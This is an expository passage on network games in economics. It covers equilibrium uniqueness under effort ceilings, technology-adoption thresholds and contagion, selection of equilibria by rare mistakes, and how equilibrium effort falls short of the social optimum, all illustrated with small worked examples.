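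If Ruth's neighbours did exactly 60 per cent of their total in the larger equilibrium, the part of her response that comes from them would shrink to 60 per cent, but α and the ceiling would stay the same. Her best response would therefore be more than 60 per cent of what it was. In the smaller equilibrium her neighbours do at least this much, so she must also be above 60 per cent, which contradicts the choice of 60. The same contradiction arises for any ratio below 100 per cent, so the two equilibria must be identical.

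The proof does not use the strength of the links, so it holds for any φ. It works for every increasing, concave response that is positive when the neighbours do nothing. Concave means that each extra unit from the neighbours adds no more than the unit before, as with a line that rises and then goes flat at L. Kennan (2001), in *Uniqueness of Positive Fixed Points for Increasing Concave Functions on Rn*, proved a related result for strictly concave responses that start from zero. His example is the square root, whose only positive fixed point (a number equal to its own square root) is 1, although 0 is also a fixed point. A 2012 working paper, *Network Games under Strategic Complementarities*, dealt with linear responses and a ceiling. The published version, by Belhaj and colleagues under the same title, covers all concave responses and some others.

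### When a more central person does more

Without a ceiling, effort is proportional to Katz-Bonacich centrality, but a ceiling can reverse the order of some people's efforts. Suppose one person has ten friends who have no other friends, and that α = 1 and φ = 0.25. Without a ceiling, her effort is 9.33 and each friend's is 3.33, while Tom, in the middle of a separate line of three, exerts 1.71. With a ceiling of 2, her effort falls to 2 and each friend's falls to 1.5, but Tom's stays at 1.71 because the ceiling does not affect him. The friends' high centrality came from their one very active neighbour, and the ceiling removes most of her effort. The order would be the same if a sufficiently weak link connected the two groups.

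Bramoullé and Kranton give a case in which the ranking holds at any φ. If everyone linked to Ruth is also linked to Tom, ignoring any link between the two, Tom does at least as much as Ruth, because he responds to everyone she responds to and perhaps to others as well. In some networks, including the star and the line of three, any two people can be compared this way, so people with more neighbours never do less. The friends of the popular person and Tom have no neighbours in common, so the comparison does not apply to them.

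### Where a shock stops

A person at the ceiling whose best unconstrained effort is well above it does not react to small changes around her. Bramoullé and Kranton call this a "dam" effect. They return to the network of two communities joined by one link and add an effort ceiling of 6. The two people who connect the communities now exert effort 6. The other six exert 5, a little less than before, because the connecting people do less.

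If the standalone return of one of those six rises slightly, her effort goes up by 1.2 per unit of the rise, and two of her group-mates each raise theirs by 0.4. The group-mate with the outside link stays at the ceiling of 6, so effort in the other community does not change. Total effort rises by 2 per unit, compared with 5.33 without the ceiling.

A fall in one person's standalone return can spread further than a rise. Given what the others do, the connecting person would like to do 6.25, which is slightly above the ceiling, so she does less only once her group-mate's standalone return has fallen by more than 0.5. The person at the other end of the link would also like to do more than the ceiling allows, and she doesn't do less until the fall exceeds 1.75. A fall between 0.5 and 1.75 therefore lowers the connecting person's action but doesn't reach the other group.

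In general, a small rise in one person's standalone return affects another's effort only if a path joins them on which everyone, including the two of them, is below the ceiling. The size of the effect is the usual weighted count of walks, restricted to walks that pass only through people below the ceiling. A new link works in the same way. On the line with everyone at 3, for example, linking Ruth to Vera changes no one's effort.

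As standalone returns rise, more people reach the ceiling, so fewer people affect one another and the effects that remain get weaker. Belhaj and colleagues call this pattern "decreasing interdependence". The line with φ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 3 goes through every stage of this pattern.

| Everyone's α | Ruth's and Vera's effort | Tom's effort | Effect on Ruth of a small rise in her α, per unit | Effect on Tom | Effect on Vera |
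|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The link between Ruth and Tom is equally strong in every row, but a researcher who observed only the middle row would see Ruth respond to her own incentives and Tom not respond to her, and might conclude that they had no influence on each other. Bramoullé and Kranton warn that most studies of peer effects ignore the limits on outcomes, which can bias their estimates.

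In supply chains the ceiling is a firm's capacity. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, models firms that each produce enough to meet their orders plus a safety margin, up to their capacity. Extra demand at a firm with spare capacity raises its orders from its suppliers, and the increase passes up the chain until it reaches a firm at capacity. The effects can still spread, however, if firms that receive less than they asked for start to order more than they need. The inflated orders go to all of their suppliers, so a supplier that had spare capacity can run short and ration customers unconnected to the original shortage.

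### When responses are not concave

The comparison of proportions relied on α being positive. Suppose instead that an activity isn't worth starting alone, with α = −0.5, and that effort cannot go below zero. The best response is then zero until the neighbours' effort is high enough, after which it rises until it reaches the ceiling and stays there. It is not concave, because its slope increases where it leaves zero.

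A pair with φ = 2 and a ceiling of 1 has three equilibria, in which both do 0, both do 0.5 or both do 1. The proof of uniqueness fails because halving Tom's effort from 1 to 0.5 now halves Ruth's as well. Massai and colleagues find the same three equilibria for a single agent whose action feeds back on itself at strength 2. In their example, there are three equilibria for any α between −1 and 0. The only equilibrium is at the floor when α is below −1 and at the ceiling when α is above 0.

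The equilibrium at 0.5 is unstable. If both partners do 0.51, their best responses rise to 0.52, then 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82 and 1. If both do 0.49, their best responses fall to 0 in the same way. Bramoullé and Kranton give a general test for equilibria in which each person is either strictly between the limits or firmly held at one of them. Such an equilibrium survives small disturbances exactly when φ times the spectral radius of the network among the people strictly between the limits is below 1. At 0.5 both partners are between the limits and the product is 2. At 0 or 1 neither partner is between the limits, so a small disturbance produces no feedback.

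Some responses that are not concave still allow only one equilibrium. The proof requires only that cutting the neighbours' effort by some percentage always cuts the response by a smaller percentage, which can hold even if the response gets steeper for a stretch. *Analysis and Interventions in Large Network Games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2021) gives a condition that does not depend on the shape of responses. It compares κ₁, the slowest rate at which anyone's marginal return falls with her own effort, with κ₂, the fastest rate at which it changes with her neighbours' total effort. If payoffs are concave in a person's own effort and links are symmetric, there is a single equilibrium whenever κ₂μ₁ < κ₁. In the linear-quadratic game κ₁ is 1 and κ₂ is φ, so this is the spectral condition φμ₁ < 1.

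### At the borderline

Massai and colleagues study what they call saturated networks, in which responses are linear between a floor of zero and a ceiling that may differ from person to person. If φμ₁ is below 1, there is one equilibrium for any standalone returns, positive or negative.

Suppose Ruth and Tom have φ = 1, a ceiling of 3 and standalone returns of zero. Each one's best response is to match the other's effort, so any equal efforts from 0 to 3 are an equilibrium. If each has a standalone return of 0.01, they push each other up by 0.01 a round until both reach 3. If the return is −0.01 instead, both end at 0, so a change of 0.02 in standalone returns moves their efforts across the whole range.

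Standalone returns need not be zero for this to happen. If Ruth's is 1 and Tom's is −1, she wants to do one more than him and he wants to do one less than her. Every pair of efforts on the line from (1, 0) to (3, 2) is then an equilibrium. Raising Ruth's standalone return to 1.01 makes (3, 2) the only equilibrium, and lowering it to 0.99 makes (0.99, 0) the only one.

For a connected network with φμ₁ = 1, Massai and colleagues show that several equilibria exist only if a weighted sum of the standalone returns is zero. When links are symmetric, the weights are eigenvector centralities, so on the line of three Tom's return counts √2 times as much as Ruth's or Vera's. Positive returns can't add up to zero, so this never happens in the game that Belhaj and colleagues solve. The limits on effort must also leave room for the differences in effort that the returns require. In a network of just Ruth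 and Tom, with returns of 4 and −4, the sum is zero, but she would have to do 4 more than he does, and the ceiling is 3. The only equilibrium has her at 3 and him at 0. His effort would be negative if it could be, so small changes in hers don't affect it. In any connected network with φμ₁ = 1, one person held at a limit in this way is enough to make the equilibrium unique, because the network among the others has a smaller spectral radius.

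If returns vary continuously, they balance exactly with probability zero. But returns that drift can pass through the point of exact balance, and the equilibrium then jumps. The same equations describe banks that owe one another money. A bank's action is what it pays, its ceiling is what it owes, and α is its outside assets less any debts it must pay first. Massai and colleagues work through an example in which three banks owe 5, 3 and 2 and lose a growing amount of outside assets, mostly at the second bank. When the total loss reaches about 6.5, the second bank can no longer pay in full. When it reaches 9, the banks' payments drop at once from 5, 1.85 and 2 to 4.4, 0 and 0, so the third bank goes from paying everything it owes to paying nothing.

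Equilibrium efforts change almost as abruptly just below the borderline. If φ is 0.99 for the pair with zero standalone returns, the equilibrium is unique and changes continuously with those returns, but raising both returns from 0 to 0.03 raises both efforts from 0 to 3. Massai and colleagues prove that, as φμ₁ approaches 1, arbitrarily small changes in standalone returns can move the equilibrium by as much as the full jump at the borderline.

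Sudden collapse also occurs in a model where people can leave the network for an outside option. *Strategic Network Abandonment* (2025) finds that when complementarities are strong, departures spread through the whole network. Participation can hold steady for a long time and then collapse suddenly, and the usual spectral and structural measures of the network predict this collapse poorly.

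## Adopting a technology: thresholds, several equilibria and spread

Many choices are discrete. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives the example of incompatible text-editing programs. An author's choice probably depends more on what her collaborators use than on what most people in the world use. Such a program can be a nuisance to the first person who adopts it but useful to the tenth, so nobody may want to adopt it alone, and several equilibria are possible.

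### From payoffs to a threshold

Suppose Ruth's workplace writes with an old program and a new one comes out. Ruth gains b for each colleague who also uses the new one, and loses c for each colleague who doesn't, because she has to convert the files they exchange. If she keeps the old program she gets 0 whatever the others do. She has to use the same program with everyone. If k of her d colleagues use the new program, adopting it brings her

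kb − (d − k)c.

This is zero or more when k(b + c) ≥ dc, that is, when

k/d ≥ c/(b + c) = q.

The adoption threshold q is the share of Ruth's colleagues who must adopt for adopting to be her best choice. If b = 3 and c = 2, q is 0.4. Each additional colleague who adopts raises her gain from adopting by b + c, here 5, so the choices are complements. At exactly the threshold she is indifferent, and we can assume she adopts.

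The messaging system that cost Ruth 3 and brought her 2 for each friend gives the same payoffs as b = c = 1 for someone with three friends. But the system's cost is fixed, so Ruth needs two friends on it however many friends she has. With b = c = 1, she needs two out of three, three out of five and four out of seven. Jackson and Zenou state that if the number required doesn't rise with the number of neighbours, then for any equilibrium on a network, the network with added links has an equilibrium in which everyone does at least as much. When the requirement is a share of neighbours, new links can make someone give up the technology. If Ruth and Tom are each other's only colleagues, both may use the new program. But if Ruth then gets three more colleagues who stick to the old one, she goes back to it as well.

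Payoffs affect behaviour only through the threshold, as Morris (2000) points out in *Contagion*. Suppose two neighbours each get 0.4 from their link if both use the old system, 0.6 if both use the new one, and nothing if they use different systems. A person then does best to switch when at least 40 per cent of her neighbours have switched. She makes the same choices as with b = 3 and c = 2, although the group gains a different amount if everyone switches.

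### The largest and the smallest equilibrium

With payoffs of this kind, nobody adopting and everybody adopting are both equilibria, and there may be others in between. Topkis's procedure shows that a game of complements with finitely many actions always has a largest equilibrium, in which each agent's action is at least as high as in any other, and a smallest one. By the lattice theorem, any two equilibria also have a smallest equilibrium above both and a largest one below both, so the equilibria form what mathematicians call a lattice. Vives and Vravosinos credit Vives and Zhou with the proof of this part.

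Suppose the messaging system's fixed cost is still 3. Ruth, Tom and Vera are all friends with one another, Vera is also friends with Nina, and Nina's only other friend is Otto. The procedure from the top starts with all five on the system. Otto has one friend there and loses 1 by staying, so he leaves. Nina now has only Vera, so she leaves too. Ruth, Tom and Vera still have two friends each and gain 1, so they stay, and the largest equilibrium has these three on the system. The procedure from the bottom starts with nobody on the system. Anyone who joined would lose 3, so nobody joins, and the smallest equilibrium has no users. Anyone who is indifferent takes the higher action when the procedure starts from the top and the lower one when it starts from the bottom.

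From other starting points, simultaneous best responses may never settle. If Ruth and Tom are each other's only colleagues and only Ruth has the new program, she drops it because he lacks it, while he adopts it because she has it. They then switch back, and so on forever.

It is also easier to predict how the largest and smallest equilibria will change. When adoption becomes more attractive, both rise or stay where they are, but an equilibrium in between can fall. Wolitzky (2022), in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course on networks, works this out for a product such as a credit card, whose value depends on its share S of the whole market, as if everybody were linked to everybody. A buyer gets xS − c, where c is the price and x is her taste for the product, and tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with x above c/S buy, so S is an equilibrium if S = 1 − c/S.

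At a price of 0.16, shares of 0.2 and 0.8 solve this equation, and a share of zero is also an equilibrium because nobody pays for a card that nobody uses. The share of 0.2 is a tipping point. If 19 per cent of people have the card, only 16 per cent want it, and after that none do. If 21 per cent have it, 24 per cent want it, and the share climbs towards 80 per cent. Cutting the price to 0.09 raises the largest equilibrium to 0.9 and lowers the tipping point to 0.1, since a cheaper card needs fewer users to spread. Above a price of 0.25, the only equilibrium is a share of zero. If 60 per cent of people had the card at a price of 0.24, raising the price to 0.26 would therefore reduce that share to zero.

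Wolitzky adds a version in which buyers arrive one after another and each makes one permanent choice. The market ends up near one of the stable shares, and which one depends on the tastes of the buyers who happen to arrive early. Examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video cassette.

### People who only join or only leave

The procedures that start from the top and the bottom find two equilibria. It is harder to determine which equilibrium people reach from a starting point in between. Neary (2026) partly answers this question in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* by letting people switch in only one direction at a time. In "contagion up", only people who want to adopt may switch, and in "contagion down", only people who want to drop out may.

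Neary's example has six people and a threshold of 0.6. Ruth is friends with Anna, Tom and Vera, so she adopts if at least two of them do. Tom's only other friend is Ben, and Vera's is Carl. Tom therefore adopts only if both Ruth and Ben do, and Vera only if both Ruth and Carl do. Anna, Ben and Carl each copy their only friend. There are four equilibria: nobody adopts; everybody adopts; only Ruth, Anna, Tom and Ben adopt; or only Ruth, Anna, Vera and Carl adopt.

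Ruth and Anna are the only people who adopt in both of the last two equilibria. They cannot be the only adopters in an equilibrium, because only one of Ruth's three friends would be adopting. Ruth drops out and Anna follows, so the largest equilibrium below both is the one in which nobody adopts. Neary proves that this method works for any two equilibria. If we start with the people who adopt in both and let people leave but not join, the process ends at the largest equilibrium below both. If we start with everyone who adopts in either and let people join but not leave, it ends at the smallest equilibrium above both.

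From any starting point, people reach an equilibrium if they first leave until nobody else wants to, and then join until nobody else wants to. This works because every adopter who remains after the first phase wants to stay, and each person who joins later gives them more reason to. The reverse order also ends at an equilibrium, and with n people either order takes at most 2n switches. Neary proves that leaving first gives the lowest equilibrium that people can reach from that starting point by best responding one at a time, in any order, and that joining first gives the highest.

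Suppose Ruth, Tom, Vera and Carl have adopted and Anna and Ben have not. Anna and Ben want to join because their only friends have adopted, while Tom wants to leave because Ben has not. Everyone eventually drops out if those who want to leave always move first, and everyone eventually adopts if those who want to join do. A single switch can be enough to narrow this range of possible outcomes.

| First switch | Lowest equilibrium still in reach | Highest equilibrium still in reach |
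|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nobody | Everybody |
| Anna joins | Ruth, Anna, Vera and Carl | Everybody |
| Tom leaves | Nobody | Ruth, Anna, Vera and Carl |
| Ben joins | Everybody | Everybody |

The range never widens again, even if several people switch at once, so early moves can permanently rule out an outcome. Some equilibria inside the range also cannot be reached. From this start, people can never end up with Ruth, Anna, Tom and Ben as the adopters. Vera would have to leave, which she does only after Ruth has left. While Vera is in, Ruth leaves only if Anna and Tom are both out. Once Ruth has left, neither of them has a reason to join, so Ruth never comes back.

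### Adopters and non-adopters side by side

Morris shows when adopters and non-adopters can coexist in equilibrium. He calls a group p-cohesive if each member has at least a share p of her neighbours inside the group. Adopting is a best response for a player when at least a share q of her neighbours adopt, and not adopting is a best response when at least a share 1 − q do not. A group can therefore be the set of adopters in equilibrium exactly when it is q-cohesive and everyone outside it forms a (1 − q)-cohesive group.

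Suppose Ruth, Tom and Vera form one team, and Anna, Ben and Carl form another. Within each team, everybody works with everybody else. The only link between the teams is that Vera also works with Anna. With b = 3 and c = 2, the threshold is 0.4. Ruth's team has adopted the new program.

Only one of Anna's three colleagues, Vera, has adopted, and one third is below the threshold of 0.4. If Anna adopted, she would gain 3 from Vera and lose 2 each on Ben and Carl, for a total of −1, so she stays with the old program, as do Ben and Carl. Vera keeps the new program because two of her three colleagues have adopted it. In Morris's terms, each team is ⅔-cohesive, which is more than the 0.4 that the adopters need to keep the new program and the 0.6 that the non-adopters need to keep the old one.

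Ruth and Tom each get 6. Vera gets 6 from her team and loses 2 on her link to Anna, so the total is 16. If all six people adopted, each of the seven links would give 3 to each of the two people it connects, for a total of 42. They don't reach this total because Anna would lose 1 by adopting next, and neither Ben nor Carl would adopt before her.

With b = 7 and c = 3, the threshold is 0.3, so Anna adopts when one of her three colleagues has adopted, and she gets 7 − 6 = 1. Ben and Carl then each have one adopter among their two colleagues and would gain 7 − 3 = 4, so they adopt too. The total payoff rises from 39 to 98. In general, adoption crosses the bridge between the teams when b is at least twice c.

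The two teams can differ in equilibrium whenever q lies between ⅓ and ⅔. Below ⅓, Anna's link to an adopter is enough to make her adopt, and above ⅔, Vera's link to a non-adopter is enough to make her stop. Jackson and Zenou connect such differences between groups with homophily, the tendency of people to link mostly with others like themselves. Two conventions can survive in a society only if its groups are divided deeply enough.

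When two technologies are equally good, so that q is ½, *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (McAlister, 2026) shows that anyone who switches to the technology that more of her neighbours use lowers the number of links between people with different technologies. An equilibrium is therefore a division of the network in which no single person can reduce the number of these links by switching. Community detection, a standard problem in the study of networks, also looks for groups with many links inside and few between them, but it usually compares the division with the network as a whole, while people in the game look only at their own neighbours. The two methods often find the same groups, but not always. For example, on a ring of four people, two neighbours can use one technology and the other two the other, which is an equilibrium because everyone is indifferent, but the usual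 community measure does not split this ring.

### When adoption reaches everyone

Suppose a few people adopt permanently, perhaps because someone gave them the program, and the others repeatedly best respond. Jackson and Zenou, adapting Morris's work, show that adoption spreads to everyone if and only if the people outside the initial group contain no subgroup that is more than (1 − q)-cohesive. Such a subgroup never adopts, because each member has less than a share q of her neighbours outside it. If there is no such subgroup, then at every stage before everyone has adopted, at least a share q of some non-adopter's neighbours have adopted, so adoption continues until it reaches everyone.

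The condition applies to every subgroup of the remaining people, so checking them only as a whole is not enough. Suppose Vera and Anna no longer work together, but each works with Nina, who is on neither team. With q = 0.4 and Ruth's team as the initial group, Nina adopts because one of her two colleagues has. She and Anna's team together are only ½-cohesive, which is below 1 − q = 0.6. But Anna's team on its own is ⅔-cohesive, so no one in it adopts.

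The location of the first adopters can matter more than their number. With the original two teams and q = 0.4, Ruth alone is enough to convert her team. Tom sees one adopter among his two colleagues and follows, and then Vera sees two among her three. Starting with three adopters in Ruth's team spreads the technology no further, but if one person in each team adopts first, all six people end up adopting.

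Morris studied an infinite population in which each person has a limited number of neighbours, and asked how high q can be for a behaviour to spread from some finite group to everyone. He calls this highest value the network's contagion threshold. It depends only on who is linked to whom.

| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| A line, each person linked to the next on either side | 1/2 |
| A square grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 |
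| A square grid with diagonals, eight neighbours each | 3/8 |
| A chain of fully linked groups of m people, each person with one link to the group on either side | 1/(m + 1) |
| A hierarchy, each person with one superior and m subordinates | 1/(m + 1) |

On the line, someone next to a row of adopters has one adopter among her two neighbours, so she adopts if q is at most ½. On the grid with four neighbours, someone facing a straight front of adopters has only one adopter among her neighbours. The people beyond the front form a ¾-cohesive group, so they never adopt if q is above ¼. If diagonal neighbours count too, three of the eight neighbours of a person at the front are adopters. Contagion is therefore harder on the four-neighbour grid than on the line, but giving each person more neighbours on the grid moves the threshold back towards ½. Morris uses such cases to warn against drawing general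 conclusions from one geometric pattern.

The threshold is never above ½ on any network. Suppose q is above ½ and count the mixed links, those that join an adopter to a non-adopter. Each new adopter has more neighbours who have adopted than neighbours who have not, so her adoption removes more mixed links than it creates. A finite group starts with finitely many mixed links, so it can convert only finitely many people. The number of mixed links also limits spread in finite populations. If ten early adopters have 30 links to outsiders and q is above ½, they can convert at most 30 people.

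Morris also shows which networks have thresholds close to ½. The threshold tends to be close to ½ when the number of people within k steps of someone grows slowly with k, which happens when her neighbours' neighbours are mostly her own neighbours. A person who needs several adopting neighbours is unlikely to have them if adoption has jumped to people who hardly know one another. In the hierarchy, for example, each person passes adoption down to m others, each of whom has one neighbour who has adopted and m who have not. Rumours and infections differ in that contact with a distant stranger speeds up their spread. Distant links need not lower the threshold much, however, if most of a person's links are local. If everyone on a line has ten neighbours on either side and also one superior and two subordinates in a hierarchy, the number of people within k steps grows exponentially, but the threshold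 is at least 10/23, about 0.43.

These thresholds apply when adoption starts from one finite group. If instead everyone starts out as an adopter with some small probability, independently of the others, Morris infers from a result by Lee and Valentinyi that the threshold on the grid with four neighbours rises from ¼ to ½. When q is between ¼ and ½, two adopting neighbours are enough to make a person adopt. A block of adopters with straight sides does not grow by itself, but if there is another adopter next to one side, the person beside her along that side has two adopting neighbours, her and someone in the block. That person adopts, then the next, until the whole row fills in. On the chain of tightly linked groups, scattered adopters make no difference to the threshold. Somewhere two adjoining groups will both start with no adopters. Each person in them has only one of her m + 1 neighbours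 outside the pair, so if q is above 1/(m + 1), nobody in the pair ever has a reason to change.

### What rare mistakes select

When everyone using the old program and everyone using the new one are both equilibria, the starting point determines which of the two people reach through best responses. In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, found that adding small random mistakes can select one of the equilibria in the long run.

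Weidenholzer's survey gives an example in which 101 people all interact with one another and the threshold is 0.4, which fits b = 3 and c = 2. In each period everyone best responds to what the others did in the period before, except that with a small probability ε a person does the opposite. Any pattern can occur at any time, but mostly everyone does the same thing. It takes about 40 mistakes in the same period to move from nobody adopting to everybody adopting, and about 60 to move back. These shifts have probabilities of the order of ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰. As ε gets smaller, the first becomes much more likely than the second, and the population spends almost all of its time with everybody adopting.

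An action is risk dominant if it is the better choice against someone who is equally likely to take either action. Adopting is risk dominant when q is below ½, which means b is larger than c. If everyone is linked to everyone and q is not too close to ½ for the size of the group, rare mistakes lead the group to the risk-dominant action in the long run, even if the other equilibrium is better for everybody. For example, if b is 2 and c is 3, the threshold q is 0.6, and in the long run people keep the old program although each would get more if they all changed.

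Reaching the long-run outcome can take a very long time, though. With 101 people and a mistake rate of 1 per cent, 40 of them make a mistake in the same period about once in 10⁵² periods. In a large population, people's initial choices therefore determine what they do for any length of time that matters. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, made this point and showed that it need not hold when people interact with only a few neighbours.

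When the same 101 people are arranged in a circle, each responds only to her two neighbours. If two neighbours adopt by mistake in the same period, each has one adopter among her two neighbours and so keeps the new program, and the people on either side of them take it up. Two neighbours make this mistake together about once in a hundred periods, and adoption then takes about fifty more to go round the circle. Reversing it would take at least 50 mistakes, because they would have to break up every pair of adjacent adopters. Both networks favour the risk-dominant action in the long run, but only the circle reaches it soon enough to matter. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment in which people on a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant action, while fixed groups of three chose the better-paying one.

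Change can be fast even when adoption cannot spread by best responses alone. Morris cites work by Young showing that it is enough for everyone to belong to some small, close-knit group. With b = 3 and c = 2, adoption in Ruth's team never crosses to Anna's by best responses. But if Ben tries the new program by mistake, Carl has one adopter among his two colleagues and switches. Anna then has two among her three and switches too, and the whole team has changed over. Going back takes at least two mistakes in the same team. So when mistakes are rare, all six people use the new program nearly all the time, and they reach this state quickly.

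Weidenholzer reports Bergin and Lipman's objection that the selection depends on how likely mistakes are in each situation. Suppose the 101 people who all interact make mistakes with probability ε when everyone has adopted but only ε² when nobody has, perhaps because they are more content with the old program. Leaving the old program now takes 40 mistakes with probability ε² each, which has a probability of the order of ε⁸⁰, while leaving the new one is still of the order of ε⁶⁰, so the old program is selected. On the circle this change makes no difference, because the two rare mistakes needed to leave the old program have a probability of the order of ε⁴, still far higher than that of the 50 or so mistakes needed to go back.

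The shape of the network can also stop mistakes from selecting a single outcome. Watts and Jackson (2001), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, compare three networks of four people. Two linked people each get 3 from their link if both use the new technology, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if their choices differ, so the threshold is ¼. One person at a time revises her choice.

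| Network of four people | Mistakes needed to go from all old to all new | Mistakes needed to go from all new to all old |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 1 | 3 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Star | 1 | 1 |

On the star, three people are linked only to the person in the centre and copy her last choice. If she makes a mistake and the others revise before she corrects it, everyone follows her, whichever technology she switched to. Both outcomes therefore keep a positive share of the time however rare mistakes become. The new technology has the larger share, because a mistake by any of the four can start the move to it, while only a mistake by the person in the centre can start the move back. Jackson and Zenou state that both outcomes survive on a star whatever the threshold is. That is a disadvantage if the risk-dominant technology is also the better one, but if it is the worse one, the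 star gives people a chance of using the better one that they would not have on the circle.

This result, too, depends on how people make mistakes. Blume and Young each studied models in which the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it loses. The person in the centre of the star loses 9 by leaving the new technology when everyone uses it, and 3 by leaving the old one when everyone uses that. As mistakes become rare, she practically never makes the first mistake, and the risk-dominant technology is again the only one that lasts. Jackson and Zenou find this assumption implausible if mistakes come from errors in calculation or unexpected changes in taste, since it makes some people's errors infinitely more likely than others'.

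## Why equilibrium effort can miss the social optimum

When Ruth and Tom write their paper, each works 8 hours a week in equilibrium and gets a payoff of 32. Neither gains by changing alone, but if both worked 9 hours, each would get 36. An extra hour of Tom's work raises Ruth's payoff by 4, and an extra hour of hers does the same for him, but each ignores the benefit to the other when deciding how long to work.

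To measure what players lose at equilibrium, economists compare it with the social optimum, the actions a planner would choose to maximise the sum of all players' payoffs. This sum weights each player's payoff equally and leaves out anyone who isn't in the game.

### What each person leaves out

In the linear-quadratic game, Ruth raises her effort until her own marginal return, α − a_i + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j, is zero. The planner adds what one more unit of her effort does for her neighbours. Neighbour j's payoff includes the term φ g_ji a_j a_i, so j gains φ g_ji a_j. If links are equally strong in both directions, the neighbours' gains add up to φ Σ_j g_ij a_j, which is also what their effort adds to Ruth's own return. The two conditions are therefore

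individual: a_i = α + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j

planner: a_i = α + 2φ Σ_j g_ij a_j.

The 2 appears because the planner counts both how the neighbours' work benefits Ruth and how her work benefits them, while Ruth counts only the benefit to herself.

In equilibrium, Ruth's private return to a little more effort is zero, so the social return is just the benefit to her neighbours that she ignores, φ Σ_j g_ij a_j. By her best response, this equals a_i − α, where α is the effort she would choose alone. The more her neighbours have raised her effort above α, the more they would benefit if she raised it a little further.

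With α = 1 and φ = 0.25, two linked people, Ruth and Tom, each exert effort 1.333 in equilibrium. The planner's condition for the pair is a = 1 + 0.5a, so each should exert effort 2. Their payoffs would then rise from 0.889 each to 1, but both have to increase their effort to get this gain. If Ruth alone goes to 2, her payoff falls to 0.667 and Tom's rises to 1.111, so their total payoff is unchanged.

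On the line, Tom does 1.714 in equilibrium and Ruth and Vera do 1.429 each. At the optimum, Tom does 4 and the other two do 3 each, and total payoff rises from 3.51 to 5. The planner's condition is the best response with φ doubled, so optimal effort is α times Katz-Bonacich centrality with a discount factor of 2φ. Longer walks count for more at the higher discount factor, which raises the effort of people in the middle relative to the others. Tom does 1.2 times as much as Ruth in equilibrium and 1.33 times as much at the optimum.

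The planner's condition also gives a quick way to check the payoffs. At the optimum, φ Σ_j g_ij a_j equals (a_i − α)/2, so agent i's payoff is ½αa_i. Total payoff is therefore ½α Σ_i a_i, which is 2 for the pair and 5 for the line. Golub derives the same total in matrix form. Jackson and Zenou's 2012 discussion paper instead gives half the sum of the squared centralities at 2φ. This uses the equilibrium payoff formula, ½a_i², which holds only when everyone plays a best response. It would give 4 instead of 2 for the pair and 17 instead of 5 for the line.

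### When more effort is always better

If both members of a pair do the same amount x, their total payoff is 2αx − (1 − 2φ)x². This total has a maximum when φ is below ½. When φ is above ½, it grows without bound as x increases, although the equilibrium is finite for any φ below 1. With α = 1 and φ = 0.6, for example, each member does 2.5 in equilibrium, but the planner's first-order condition gives x = −5, which is not an optimum.

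In a general network, the planner's problem has a finite solution only if 2φμ₁ < 1. The reasoning is the same as for the potential function, except that the sum of payoffs counts each link twice, which doubles the upward curvature the links add. On the line, φ must be below 0.354 for an optimum to exist and below 0.707 for an equilibrium to exist.

The planner's solution in Yan's *Cooperative Solutions for Network Games with Quadratic Utilities* also requires total payoff to curve down in every direction, but the paper then checks only changes in one person's effort at a time. This is not enough, because in the pair with φ = 0.6, total payoff curves down when either person changes effort alone but up when they change it together.

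Ruth and Tom's paper, with φ = ½, is exactly on the border. If both work x hours, each gets 4x, so working longer always makes both better off. This is unrealistic because a quadratic cost rises too slowly to describe very long weeks when the benefits of working together are this strong.

The loss from uncoordinated choices grows quickly as φ approaches the planner's limit. For a pair with α = 1:

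| φ | Effort in equilibrium | Effort at the optimum | Payoff each in equilibrium | Payoff each at the optimum | Ratio of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.617 | 0.625 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.889 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5 | 1.39 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 1.82 | 10 | 1.65 | 5 | 3.03 |
| 0.49 | 1.96 | 50 | 1.92 | 25 | 13 |

Golub proves a general version of the result in the last column. Over all positive standalone returns, the largest possible ratio of optimal to equilibrium payoff is (1 − ρ)²/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ = φμ₁. The ratio reaches this maximum when standalone returns are proportional to eigenvector centrality. On the line with φ = 0.25, the maximum is 1.427, and equal standalone returns give a ratio of 1.424.

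The formula assumes that links are equally strong in both directions and that everyone has the same cost of effort. The cost condition matters because dividing Ruth's payoff by her own cost coefficient doesn't change her best response, but it does change the weight of her payoff in the planner's sum. For networks with links that are stronger in one direction, Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, derive an upper bound on the ratio, comparing the optimum with an outcome from which nobody can gain much by deviating. Their bound assumes weak links and is loose. For a pair with φ = 0.2, the bound is 5.6 and the true ratio is 1.07.

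A ceiling on effort can remove the gap. On the line with α = 1, φ = 1 and a ceiling of 3, everyone chooses 3 in equilibrium, which is also what the planner would choose. With a ceiling, the shortfall is largest when feedback is moderately strong, and it disappears once feedback is strong enough to push everyone to the ceiling.

### Better in total, but not for everyone

Both people in the pair gain from moving to the optimum, as do all three on the line, but in other networks some people lose. Suppose one person has ten friends who have no other friends, with α = 1 and φ = 0.05. In equilibrium, her effort is 1.54 and each friend's is 1.08. At the optimum, hers is 2.22 and each friend's is 1.22. Her payoff falls from 1.18 to 1.11, while each friend's rises from 0.58 to 0.61. Her extra effort helps all ten friends, but their extra effort doesn't help her enough to offset what she loses by increasing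 her own.

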